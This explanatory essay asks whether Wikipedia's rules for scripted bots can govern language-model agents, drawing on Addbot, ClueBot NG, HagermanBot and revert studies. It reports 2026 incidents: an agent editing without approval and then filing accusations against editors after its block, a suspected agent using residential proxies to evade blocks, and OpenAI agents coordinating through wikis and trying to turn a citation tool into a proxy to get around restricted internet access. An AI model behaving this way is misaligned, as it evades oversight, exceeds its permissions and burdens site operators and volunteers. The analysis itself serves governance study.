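# Whether the rules for scripted wiki bots can govern language-model agents

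## How does Wikipedia govern bots, and how do agents differ from them?

Volunteers write and maintain Wikipedia, and programs do a good part of the maintenance. A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages from its own account without a person deciding on each change. The first one appeared in 2002. Bots repair dead links, archive old discussions, revert vandalism and create short articles from tables of data. Geiger (2011) reported in *The Lives of Bots* that 17 of the 20 most prolific accounts on the English-language edition were bots, and that bots made about 16% of all its edits.

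Most of these programs are scripted bots, which follow rules that their programmers wrote. A bot requests a page through an interface meant for software, receives the text, applies its rules and sends back a changed version. Wikipedia's *Help:Creating a bot* warns that somebody else may save the page in the meantime or the request may time out, and that bots run into these problems more often than people because they do more work.

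English Wikipedia's rules for bots developed around scripts like these. In 2026 language-model agents, programs in which an AI model picks the steps, began editing the same pages, and it is unclear how many of the old rules fit them. The same problem arises in any shared system, meaning a site, codebase or database that many people edit and depend on.

### Why bots face stricter rules than people

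Wikipedia's May 2024 bot policy lists three reasons for holding bots to high standards before they run: bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny than a person's would, and a bot that malfunctions or is misused may cause severe disruption. These risks compound one another. A person who misunderstands a formatting rule spoils a few pages before another editor notices, while a bot with the same mistake in its code repeats it on every matching page. Unless the operator has explicit approval for a higher rate, a bot is customarily limited to twenty edits a minute, which still allows 1,200 an hour.

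The lower scrutiny is partly deliberate. Volunteers look for bad edits in a running list called recent changes. An approved bot normally receives a bot flag, an account setting that marks its edits as automated and hides them from that list by default. This keeps routine edits from burying the ones that need human review, but Geiger notes that editors also stop reviewing what the bot does. The checking therefore has to happen before the bot has permission to run.

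Even trivial automation can upset people. In 2006, editors argued over HagermanBot, which added signatures to unsigned discussion comments. Human editors had already been doing this occasionally, sometimes days late, but a growing number of editors objected when the bot did it immediately and every time. The dispute ended with a way for people to opt out. One administrator thought that "bots ought to be better behaved than people", and Geiger argues that this understanding still underlay bot development when he wrote.

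### The four controls

A bot needs approval for each task before starting it. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the bot and answers for its edits, files a public request. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the request must state precisely what the bot will do and should link to discussions showing that other editors want it done. The operator must also give the bot's schedule and editing rate, and should have experience with the kind of work proposed. Other editors can comment and ask questions.

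The Bot Approvals Group decides whether to approve a bot. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes the group as a standing committee of volunteers that has existed in some form since 2004. The group approves a scope, the set of actions that the bot may carry out, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator of a bot that archives one project's discussions may change how old a thread must be before the bot archives it, but should probably file again before archiving another project's page. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, which even skilled drivers need and which does not permit them to speed.

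Before approving a task, a member of the group typically authorises a short supervised trial with a limit on edits or days. The bot should work slowly enough for people to review its edits. The operator checks the edits and repairs any mistakes, and the group can extend the trial if problems turn up. The group can skip the trial when a task is technically simple and uncontroversial, especially if it trusts the operator. Small tests on sandbox pages, which exist for experiments, need no approval.

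Wikipedia's bot policy holds the operator responsible for everything the bot account does for as long as the bot runs, and requires the operator to repair any damage. The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's own account. The operator should reply promptly and civilly to questions and complaints, without using the bot account to do so. If neither the bot nor its operator makes an edit or other logged action for two years, the bot's approvals lapse. The Bot Approvals Group can withdraw approval from a task, but it has no authority over the operator's personal conduct, which is handled through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures.

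The last control is a means of stopping the bot, and Wikipedia has two ways to do this. Many bots check a stop page, a wiki page that other people can edit to switch the bot off. This works only if the author programmed the bot to check the page, and Wikipedia's bot policy suggests such a mechanism but does not require it of every bot. The other way is a block, which the site's servers enforce against an account or network address, so it works however the bot is programmed. Administrators, who are editors with extra technical powers, may block a bot that runs without approval or outside its scope. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators when Geiger and Halfaker wrote. If a bot seriously malfunctions, editors usually try the stop page first and then talk to the operator. If there is no stop page, or the matter is urgent, they ask an administrator for a block.

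### Addbot and the language links

A request from February 2013 shows how this process works. At that time, the text of each Wikipedia article contained hidden links to the same article in other languages. The English page on Japan, for example, linked to the French page "Japon". People first maintained these links by hand, and later dozens of bots did. Wikidata, a central database shared by all the language editions, then replaced this system. In a discussion at The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's community newspaper, Lydia Pintscher of Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation behind Wikidata, told editors that language links would now appear in the sidebar automatically. This made a very large number of old links in the article text unnecessary.

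Removing the redundant links still needed consent. Wikipedia's *Wikidata interwiki RFC*, a public discussion that editors opened in January 2013, began with the problem that English Wikipedia had a long-standing precedent against edits that make no visible change to a page, such as removing a redundant link. One editor later recalled, on Wikipedia's *Talk:Wikidata/Archive 1*, that the discussion produced no consensus for limiting removals. The only worry with much support was that the edits would flood people's watchlists, which list changes to the pages they follow. Each bot nevertheless needed its own request to do the work.

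Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland, filed a proposal for his bot, Addbot, on 14 February, the 32nd task he had applied for under that account. Geiger and Halfaker reproduce the short proposal. Addbot would check whether Wikidata had an entry for a given English article. If so, the bot would fetch the list of language links in that entry and delete those links from the article. Anyone could apply this rule to an article by hand and know what the bot would do.

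Members of the Bot Approvals Group discussed the request and approved a full-scale run within two days. Geiger and Halfaker mention no trial in their account of those two days, so it is unclear whether Addbot had one. Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18* (2013), a related request from that April, shows the kind of testing and questions such a task could involve. The operator had already made two test edits, one with a faulty link in the edit summary, the short note that accompanies each change. Shoreland asked where the bot would get its list of pages. There was also a question about edit conflicts, since Addbot was already working on the same links.

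Addbot ran on English Wikipedia from 5 to 25 March 2013 and undid 146,614 contributions by other bots, or roughly 7,300 a day. Shoreland had meanwhile sought approval from other language editions, and he kept a central page showing which had agreed and where the bot would run next. The work finished as planned, with no major objections.

Geiger and Halfaker use this example to answer *Even Good Bots Fight*, which counted reverts between bots and concluded that Wikipedia's bots were in widespread conflict. By that measure, Addbot's three weeks of edits would be the most aggressive attack by one bot on others ever recorded, but the request and the discussions show that they were planned maintenance.

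### What an agent is

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "agents" for AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. The agents that matter for wikis are language-model agents, in which a language model runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal.

The model is a program that learned from an enormous quantity of writing and produces text in response to text. The operator supplies instructions in ordinary language that describe the goal and any limits. The tools are functions that the surrounding software can run, such as searching the web, fetching a wiki page or saving an edit. The software sends the model the instructions and a description of the tools. The model's output names a tool and how to use it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to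 the text so far and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the software reaches a limit. The model version, instructions, tools and permissions make up the agent's configuration, and changing any of them can change what the agent does.

Suppose an operator told an agent to do Addbot's job of removing language links that Wikidata already holds. On one article, the agent might make the same edit Addbot would have made. On the next, it might also correct a misspelt heading, or leave a link in place because of a comment in the page's text. The instruction allowed both of these actions, although nobody wrote a rule that produced them.

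### Three differences from a script

A bug in Addbot's link-removal code might have made it miss language links or remove the wrong ones, but the code had no way to write a biography. An agent with a tool for saving pages can make nearly any edit that a person with an account can make, and the same configuration can fix a link, draft an article, and argue on a discussion page. Its instructions may confine it to one task, but that limit holds only as far as the model follows them. The software around the model can impose a firmer limit, for instance by offering only a tool that deletes links, though each such restriction removes some of the generality that was the reason for using an agent.

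A script like Addbot's is also deterministic, meaning that it makes the same edit every time it is given the same page and the same Wikidata entry. Its mistakes therefore recur whenever the same conditions do, so people can reproduce them, trace them to a line of code and fix them. Agents are usually nondeterministic, meaning that they can give different outputs for the same input. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software normally picks among them partly at random. Because each step becomes part of the input to the next, a small early difference can lead to a different edit. Operators can often turn the randomness down or off, but this only partly solves the problem, because a slight change in a page's wording can still change what the agent does, and the company that supplies the model may replace it with a new version.

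Whether people can audit a program depends on what they want to inspect, its edits or its code. The edits are open in both cases. Wikipedia's software saves a public history of every page, with the account and time of each revision, and it does so no matter what kind of editor pressed save. An agent on an ordinary account is in one respect easier to watch than Addbot was, because it has no bot flag to hide its edits from recent changes. (Volunteers may have no idea that they are looking at an agent, of course.)

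Wikipedia's bot policy encourages operators to publish their code but doesn't require it, although operators of bots with administrator powers must show unpublished code to Bot Approvals Group members or administrators who ask. Someone who reads the code of a scripted bot like Addbot can work out what it will do to a page it has never edited. If an agent's operator publishes its loop, instructions and list of tools, readers can learn what the agent is able to do and what the operator wanted from it, but not which edit it will make. That depends on the billions of numbers inside the model, which many AI companies keep private and which nobody can read as a set of rules even when a company releases them. A log of the agent's steps would help explain an edit afterward, but the operator normally keeps the log, and the May 2024 policy doesn't require operators to publish it.

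The Addbot case suggests why a bot's request and code matter even when its edit history is complete. Geiger and Halfaker point out that reverts can come from disagreement over the goal or the method, or from a personal grudge, and that these causes are hard or impossible to tell apart using edit metadata. Shoreland's request and code gave the reason in Addbot's case. An agent's edit history is just as complete, but the agent's code explains much less of it.

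These properties don't always occur together. ClueBot NG, which has reverted vandalism on English Wikipedia since 2010, uses a neural network trained on past examples, so its author didn't write the rules it uses to tell vandalism from good edits. But it is still a narrow program that scores an edit and then reverts it or leaves it alone, and people can count how often it is wrong. An agent differs from the usual script in all three ways, because it is more general, less deterministic and not governed by readable code.

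### Agents under the existing rules

The May 2024 text of Wikipedia's bot policy mentions neither language models nor agents. It defines a bot by whether a person still makes the decisions after launch, not by the technique the program uses, so an agent that edits unattended appears to qualify. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that administrators took that view in March 2026, when they blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without prior approval. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by October the unauthorised editors included agents belonging to OpenAI.

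Editors were less sure whether agents fall under the policy's section on bot-like editing, which lets administrators act against fast or large-scale disruptive editing by a person or a program. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes a long discussion in early 2026 in which some editors held that this section already covered agents, while others replied that an agent can edit at a human pace and never fall under it. The disagreement suggests that the rules did not yet name agents explicitly. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's new guideline on AI text, had the opposite worry about speed. He says in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent can run all day and night and disrupt far more than a human editor could. Both concerns are valid, since an operator can run the same agent slowly or fast.

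That guideline, which editors adopted in March 2026, prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes its two exceptions: suggesting basic copyedits to an editor's own writing, subject to human review, and translating articles from other language editions under separate guidance. The rule covers text whether a person or a program submits it. An agent that only deleted redundant language links would write no article text, so on a plain reading the guideline wouldn't apply to it, and its operator would have to file the same kind of request that Shoreland filed in 2013.

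## Which bot rules assumed a simple, predictable program?

No rule on English Wikipedia requires a bot to be simple, but some of the rules work only if it is. The clearest example is in Wikipedia's bot policy, which bars unsupervised bots from making context-sensitive changes that would normally need a person's attention. A context-sensitive change is right in one place and wrong in another. Correcting spelling counts, because a script that replaces every "recieve" with "receive" will also alter a quotation that reproduces the original writer's mistake. The policy also mentions converting British English to American and adding labels that mark a phrase as evasive. Its reason for the ban is that operators generally can't account for every possible false positive, meaning correct text that a program wrongly changes.

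The policy allows two exceptions if other editors agree. The first is for an operator who can show that there will be no false positives, for example in a one-time run with a complete list of changes from a database dump (a downloadable copy of the site's contents). The second is for tasks that editors let a bot do unsupervised even though it will make mistakes, such as reverting vandalism, where they accept a certain rate of false positives.

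A complete list of planned edits is good evidence of what a script will do, because the script will make those edits and no others. An agent might draw up such a list and then make different edits. To avoid this, its operator could have people check the list and then have an ordinary script make the edits. This would meet the rule, but the agent would only be proposing edits, and somebody would have to read them all.

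Foreseeing every false positive is harder with an agent than with a script, because an agent's mistakes don't follow from a rule that someone wrote down. One could still argue that agents need this rule less, since a language model takes in the surrounding text and may well recognise that a misspelling is inside a quotation, which a search-and-replace script can't. If agents do make fewer mistakes, that would help their operators mainly when they ask editors to accept an error rate.

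### What the other rules need

The table shows what the policy's other main rules require of a program. Several require nothing, because they concern the operator or the site's servers.

| Rule | Property it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A request states precisely what the bot will do | Narrow, predictable behaviour | The operator can't describe edits that the program has yet to choose |
| A completely new task usually needs a new request | Narrow behaviour | A script needs new code for a new task, so the operator knows when one begins |
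| Small fixes need no fresh approval | Predictable effects | A changed line of code usually affects a known part of the bot's work |
| A supervised trial normally comes before approval | Consistent behaviour | The trial edits have to resemble the later ones |
| Duplicates of existing tasks can skip the trial | Consistent behaviour across bots | Experience with one bot is a guide to another that follows the same rule |
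| The bot flag hides edits from recent changes by default | Predictable behaviour | Fewer people look at the edits as they come in |
| Operators of bots with administrator powers show unpublished code to reviewers who ask | Readable code | Reviewers use the code to work out what the bot will do |
| A bot that takes orders from other editors verifies who they are | A fixed channel for commands | An agent may also act on instructions in other text that it reads |
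| A stop page, where there is one, switches the bot off | Reliable obedience | The program has to check the page and act on it every time |
| The operator repairs any damage | None, though repeated errors help | A bug often leaves the same mark on every page, which makes the damage easier to find |
| The task has consensus | None | People can agree on a goal whatever program pursues it |
| The bot has its own account and a named operator | None | The rule concerns the person responsible |
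| The bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval | None | Anyone can count the edits |
| Administrators can block the bot | None | The servers enforce the block |

The rule on mass page creation also applies equally well to any program. It requires approval for large-scale article creation by automated or semi-automated means. Editors never agreed on how many articles count as large-scale, although nobody opposed a suggestion of "more than 25 or 50".

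Very simple programs can create tens of thousands of articles. In October 2002, a program called Rambot used United States census data to write 33,832 short articles about American places. Rickard (2023), in *An Intelligent Wikipedia*, reports that this increased the size of Wikipedia by 40%, while Tetteroo (2024), in *Autonomous Agents and Cultures of Participation*, puts the increase at more than 60%. Tetteroo notes that editors still argue fiercely about whether bots should produce so much content, even when it is accurate.

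### ClueBot NG, a bot that learned its rules

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) described bots as "predictable automatons" in *Even Good Bots Fight*. This is a fair description of most Wikipedia bots. Most use basic text matching or rules of thumb, and only some use machine learning, according to *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines.

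ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism, is one of the bots that do use machine learning. It had made 6.3 million edits by October 2023, according to Rickard. The website reframetech compares it to an email spam filter. Its neural network learns from edits that people have judged to be vandalism or acceptable. The bot scores each new edit by how closely it matches known vandalism, along with factors such as the user's past contributions, and reverts the edit if the score is above a threshold.

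The threshold determines the false-positive rate. Raising it protects more good edits but lets more vandalism through. Developers can test the program on edits that people have already judged and that weren't used in training, then count how many good ones it would revert at each threshold. Wikipedia's bot policy leaves the acceptable rate to consensus.

Gizmodo's *The Bots That Run Wikipedia* reports the developers' claim that ClueBot NG catches 55% of all vandalism. A bot is hard to judge on this figure alone, because even a low false-positive rate can produce many mistakes when most edits are good. Suppose ClueBot NG scored 10,000 edits, including 500 that were vandalism, and caught 275 of the 500. If it also reverted 1% of the 9,500 good edits, it would make 95 mistakes, about a quarter of all its reverts. At 0.1%, it would make nine or ten mistakes, about 3% of its reverts.

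ClueBot NG was probably still deterministic between retrainings, since a trained network of this kind normally gives the same input the same score. Retraining it on new data could change the scores it gave edits, but editors let it run anyway.

ClueBot NG seems to have been governable because its task is narrow, so people can easily tell whether a revert was right and restore a good edit that it removed. An agent told to improve the sourcing of chemistry articles could cite a source that doesn't support the sentence, delete a good source, or rewrite a correct claim. These errors do different amounts of harm, which a single false-positive rate wouldn't capture. But if an operator used a language model only to decide whether to revert an edit, editors could judge it much as they judge ClueBot NG.

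### HagermanBot and the right to enforce a norm

A bot can also be entirely predictable and still cause a dispute. HagermanBot, which signed other people's unsigned comments, won approval in about a day in December 2006. Geiger recounts that one member of the Bot Approvals Group requested a proof of concept and asked a technical question, and that no other editors took part. The bot signed 790 comments on its first day and made just over 5,000 edits in the next five. Its operator, Hagerman, promptly fixed its bugs, but many of the complaints were about what it did when working properly.

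An editor called Sensemaker signed comments by typing the name instead of using the standard code, which adds a link and a time. The bot didn't recognise this as a signature and added its own about a dozen times in its first few days. When Sensemaker asked how to stop it, Hagerman agreed to an exemption within ten minutes and soon changed the bot's code. He then reversed the change because another editor argued that discussions needed timestamps.

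Hagerman's supporters pointed out that the guideline on signatures was well established and that the bot had approval. Sensemaker objected to forcing the bot on people who had expressly asked for an exemption. The editor Rich Farmbrough thought the supporters had read the guideline correctly but suggested an opt-out list to avoid what he called "botophobia". Hagerman agreed the next day.

Farmbrough also created a template called "nobots", which editors can place on a page to tell bots to stay away. It works only if the bot's programmer has written code to check for it. One operator wrote a 75-line function for this, which developers soon cut to four lines that others could copy. The Bot Approvals Group never made the feature mandatory for every bot, but operators often had to justify leaving it out, and some requests failed because of the omission.

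An agent that enforced a style guideline on every page could start the same argument, since the objections weren't about how the program worked. The compromise did depend on how it worked, because a few lines of code could guarantee that the bot would skip any page with the opt-out template. Telling a language model to respect the template would give a weaker guarantee, but an operator could put the old check in the software around the model to block changes to those pages.

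### What visible edits reveal

People learned what HagermanBot was doing by seeing its edits. A 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues describes Wikipedia's bots as open-source, but the site's bot policy only encourages operators to publish their code, so oversight has largely relied on the edits. Two studies of reverts, which are edits that undo another editor's change, reached very different conclusions about how well the system was working.

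For their 2016 study, Tsvetkova and colleagues collected reverts from 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years. They computed a short digital fingerprint of the text after each edit and counted a revert when it matched the fingerprint of an earlier version. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people about three times each. But bots make far more edits, and reverts of other bots made up about 0.2% of their edits, while reverts of other people made up 7.9% of people's edits.

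Reverts were also more likely to go both ways between bots than between people. On English Wikipedia, this happened in 46% of bot pairs with any reverts, compared with 9% of such human pairs. The researchers concluded that bots behaved "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans", and suggested this was because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the disagreement they found was between bots that maintained links between language editions. They believed it had ended by the time they wrote, because Wikidata had taken over those links.

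Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis for seven language editions up to the end of 2016, using a new list of 6,522 bot accounts. They found 924,945 reverts between bots, including 561,936 in articles. In 93.9% of the article reverts, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. The median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days, which is long for an edit conflict.

The two results on retaliation are compatible because the studies measured different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair of bots as reciprocal if each had reverted the other anywhere in the encyclopedia. Geiger and Halfaker looked for bots that reverted each other on the same article, which is closer to what people usually mean by an edit war.

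Geiger and Halfaker also investigated why the bots had made these edits. They read the page histories, approval requests and discussions behind individual cases. They then sorted the full set with more than 60 patterns that matched wording in edit summaries, and checked random samples of the results. Repairs to language links and redirects made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles.

One of these cases involved the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A redirect is a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the article. In February 2009 an editor changed the punctuation of the article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect that still pointed to the old title. Another editor changed the title back later that year, and a second bot, DarknessBot, updated the redirect again. This counted as a revert of Xqbot's edit, although both bots used the same code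 and were responding to title changes by editors who disagreed about a dash.

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts in articles, and at most 4%, were real conflicts between bots. Their explanation of the reverts is better because they examined the reasons for them as well as the pattern. Both were longtime Wikipedia editors, which helped them interpret the records, though Halfaker also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site.

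Some of the reported conflicts were real, and these came from simple programs too. FrescoBot shortened a certain kind of link, while Mathbot kept restoring the longer form in its lists of mathematics topics. From April 2010 to October 2012, they reverted each other 41 times on one page before anyone raised the problem with the developer who fixed it.

In July 2016 a bug caused Cyberbot II to delete parts of references when it was meant to add links to archived copies. AnomieBOT repaired the references and Cyberbot II broke them again. The two reverted each other 396 times before editors complained and Cyberbot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug. Cyberbot II's edit summaries read "Rescuing 1 sources" throughout.

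That false summary shows a weakness in Geiger and Halfaker's method, which they acknowledge, since a summary records what the developer programmed the bot to report. The method also benefits from repetition, because an operator normally writes a script's summary once and a single search pattern can then find thousands of edits of the same kind. An agent can write a new summary for every edit, and a mistaken one may be wrong in a different way each time. Two agents could also undo each other's work without restoring the exact earlier text, and the fingerprint method would miss it.

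### Is Wikipedia a model for governing AI?

Several writers have suggested that others who govern AI should learn from Wikipedia's bots. Downes, in *Wikipedia’s bot army* on Downes.ca, passes on an argument by Donald Clark, who used AI to find teaching material at WildFire. Clark calls Wikipedia's bot governance "a model worth copying". He admires its strict rules for nearly 3,000 bot tasks, which let software do repetitive work while people stay in control. He also thinks practitioners, who know what needs doing, have achieved more than the many groups set up to discuss AI ethics.

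Clark says that the bots "are not machine learning AI" but that the lessons for AI are clear. ClueBot NG does use machine learning, and Clark doesn't explain why rules for well-defined tasks should work for programs whose tasks aren't well defined. An example from his own work shows the difficulty. WildFire's software added Wikipedia links to a medical course in which a nurse asked a child to "blow", and it linked the word to the article on cocaine. Clark answers that people can catch such errors before publication. But an unsupervised bot has nobody to catch them, which is why Wikipedia has a rule on context-sensitive changes.

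In their 2024 review, Tsvetkova and colleagues make the more careful argument that Wikipedia governs bots successfully without giving up distributed development or a variety of programs. For example, when ClueBot NG went down, other bots and people using different tools were also looking for vandalism, so editors still dealt with it, though more slowly. Tetteroo puts more weight on the harm from such outages, citing research that found they severely hampered finding and reverting vandalism.

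Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute the system's success partly to the "algorithmic simplicity, independence, and heterogeneity" of the bots. This makes it difficult to apply the same system to agents. Nearly all the bots in Wikipedia's record were simple, so we can't tell from the record how much of the success came from the rules and how much from the bots. Agents may also be less independent of one another, because many operators can build on the same language model and their agents may then share its mistakes. Tetteroo has a similar worry about bots built on ChatGPT, which he says lack diversity and decentralisation because they draw on one shared, global source of information.

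Tetteroo claims less for Wikipedia than Clark does. He acknowledges that current AI can do things that only the most recent research on bots covers, but thinks Wikipedia is still an excellent place to see what happens when a community no longer consists only of people. His main concern is that if bots write content, people would end up checking the bots' work for errors, as bots now do for people. Volunteers might then feel that their work mattered less and lose the motivation to contribute.

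Wikipedia's handling of failures is probably the best evidence for copying its approach. Among the cases they examined, Geiger and Halfaker found no bot conflict that Wikipedians hadn't already noticed and resolved. They credit this to developers who answer complaints and fix their bots. An agent's operator can answer complaints just as promptly, but may not be able to fix the agent the same way. Cyberbot II's developer could find and correct the faulty code, whereas an agent's operator may only be able to change the instructions or restrict the tools, then watch whether the mistake comes back.

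## How did agents edit Wikimedia sites in 2026 without approval?

Wikipedia's software saves a program's edits whether or not the program has approval. People enforce the approval rule afterwards, when they notice that an account is automated and an administrator blocks it. This works fairly well for scripted bots. Their operators usually want a bot flag, which gives them a reason to apply, and an unapproved script tends to attract attention by making the same change to page after page. The agents that edited in 2026 did so without a request for approval, and at least one worked at about the pace of a person.

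Editors had a rule about AI-written articles, but it was narrow and only a few months old. The guideline of 24 November 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, barred using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch", so an agent that rewrote half of an existing article didn't break it.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an agent began editing English Wikipedia through an account called TomWikiAssist. The agent combined Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, with OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without waiting for a person. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software firm Covexent, operated it. Jacobs told the news site 404 Media that he thought important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the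 ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026).

The agent edited pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting and wrote several new ones. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent lists three of them: Long Bets (a site for public wagers about the future), Constitutional AI (a way of training a model on written principles) and Scalable Oversight (research on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors).

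Volunteers noticed the agent because they review every new article on English Wikipedia. The Wikipedian reports that reviewers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. It describes the Long Bets article as a competent summary that might pass a casual review but not an expert one. Editors later replaced that article with a redirect. The reviewers were checking new articles rather than looking for bots, so they might have missed the agent if it had only edited existing pages.

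The agent soon replied that it was an AI agent. It also added a notice to its user page saying "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add," but Wikipedia's rules place that responsibility on the operator. The administrator Chaotic Enby then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Wikipedia's bot policy lets any administrator do this without first showing that the edits were bad. The agent didn't dispute the block in *The Interrogation*, a post on its blog dated 12 March: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair" (TomWikiAssist, 2026).

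A blocked account can normally still edit its own talk page, where other editors leave it messages. Less than a week after the block, Chaotic Enby asked there what the agent was for and whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to by itself. The agent replied that Jacobs had set a general direction and that it had picked the articles. According to the agent's blog, Jacobs didn't review the edits before they went live.

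A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. In this case, the operator's account is similar to the agent's. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) cites 404 Media's report that Jacobs told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. If nobody decided on the individual edits, the agent was a bot under Wikipedia's definition.

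After an editor posted a string of text meant to make Claude stop working, the agent added a section to its talk page with "Conduct concerns" in the heading. There it accused the editor of breaking three of Wikipedia's conduct rules. It cited the civility rule because the editor had used the word "clanker", an insult for robots, and the harassment rule because of the string of text. It also described requests for the operator's identity as a personal attack on the operator. The agent was blocked and could not file a complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

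More posts followed on the agent's blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Several news outlets presented them as an angry machine's protests, but Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The posts are therefore poor evidence that an agent will start a public campaign by itself after a block. They are also incomplete. The Wikipedian points out that *The Interrogation* never mentions the conduct complaint.

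Accounts differ on how long the agent had been editing. Gizmodo quotes another passage from the agent's blog, "I'd been editing for weeks, the edits were cited and accurate", and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* also says it wrote articles for weeks. But The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK both date its first edits to the first week of March, less than a week before reviewers flagged it on the 6th. The shorter period is more likely, because The Wikipedian based its account on the talk pages and the agent may have got its own history wrong.

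The number of edits is also uncertain. The agent's blog describes "editing at scale", but The Wikipedian found that the agent edited at a human pace and volume. Reporters' Lab mentions only "several articles" and edits to other pages, an amount that a keen human editor could do in a few days.

### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent on the administrators' noticeboard. An account called HermeneuticMind was adding AI-generated text to a range of articles and ignoring warnings from other editors. It was also using residential proxies, which disguise traffic by routing it through home internet connections. Blocks on network addresses work poorly against this because the operator can switch to another household's address. The account stopped editing without ever explaining itself, and an administrator blocked it.

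The evidence that this account was an agent is weaker than for TomWikiAssist, which admitted to being one. The Wikipedian is the only outlet known to have described the case, and it calls the account a suspected agent. Its author used Claude to help analyse the long talk pages, though he says the editorial judgments are all his own. A person who pasted text from a chatbot and ignored messages could have left a similar record.

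Some editors also wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke on them. Another editor replied that it made no practical difference, because Wikipedia would treat an agent and a person pretending to be one the same way. This is true of the decision to block an account, but less true of what happens next, since a person who gets bored will stop, while an operator can leave an agent running or start another.

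### The March guideline

The day after the HermeneuticMind report, editors adopted the broader guideline on AI text. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor known as Chaotic Enby, had proposed it with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who deal with AI-generated material. Lebleu had also blocked TomWikiAssist earlier that month. Editors had previously disagreed about how strict to be, but Lebleu told 404 Media that "the mood was shifting, with holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (quoted in Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

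The guideline bans AI-written article text on the grounds that such text often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies. Bluerasberry and colleagues, citing Search Engine Journal, name two of these policies, the ban on original research and the requirement that readers be able to verify an article's claims.

The copyediting exception, as quoted by Reporters' Lab, lets editors incorporate some of a model's suggestions after human review, "provided the LLM doesn’t introduce content of its own". An editor may therefore accept a smoother sentence from a model but not a new fact. Gizmodo summarizes the exception more strictly, saying that editors may get copyedits to their own writing as long as the copyedits include no AI-generated text.

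Support for the rule was overwhelming, although press reports disagree on the count. Gadget Review gives it as 40 to 2 and other reports as 44 to 2, while Reporters' Lab mentions only a discussion with more than 40 editors. David Lovett, a longtime editor, told Reporters' Lab that he liked the spirit of the rule but didn't think it was strict enough.

The main change for agents was that the rule now covered existing articles. HermeneuticMind's edits might not have broken the November guideline, but the same edits made two days later would have broken the new one. The new guideline also made it easier for editors to justify removing a passage, because they no longer needed to show that a program had submitted it, only that a language model had written it.

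But a rule about article text doesn't cover everything an agent can do on a wiki, and the next known case involved almost no article text.

### OpenAI's agents

In the autumn of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had tried to break into websites and online services, sometimes successfully. Some of the agents came from OpenAI. According to Willison, these agents found they could edit public wikis and spent weeks using them to exchange thousands of messages and work together on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. The wikis didn't belong to the Wikimedia Foundation, but the Foundation decided to check its own sites for similar activity.

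On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported finding edits that it believed came from agents operated by OpenAI. Almost all were test edits in sandboxes, and none were on pages that general readers would normally see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool that can fetch details of a source from another website. The Foundation thinks these edits were potentially malicious attempts to turn the tool into a proxy for retrieving data from other sites. Such a proxy might be useful to an agent with restricted internet access because the agent's requests would appear to come from Wikimedia.

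Other agents tried to use Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, in the same way, but failed. Attempts to compromise the tool also failed. Some agents wrote notes there about their tasks, but the Foundation found no sign that they used the notes to coordinate. It also found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The agents had their largest effect by reading the sites. The Foundation believes that OpenAI's agents made millions of automated requests through its APIs and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, its library of images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search the Wikidata database. The Foundation says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May.

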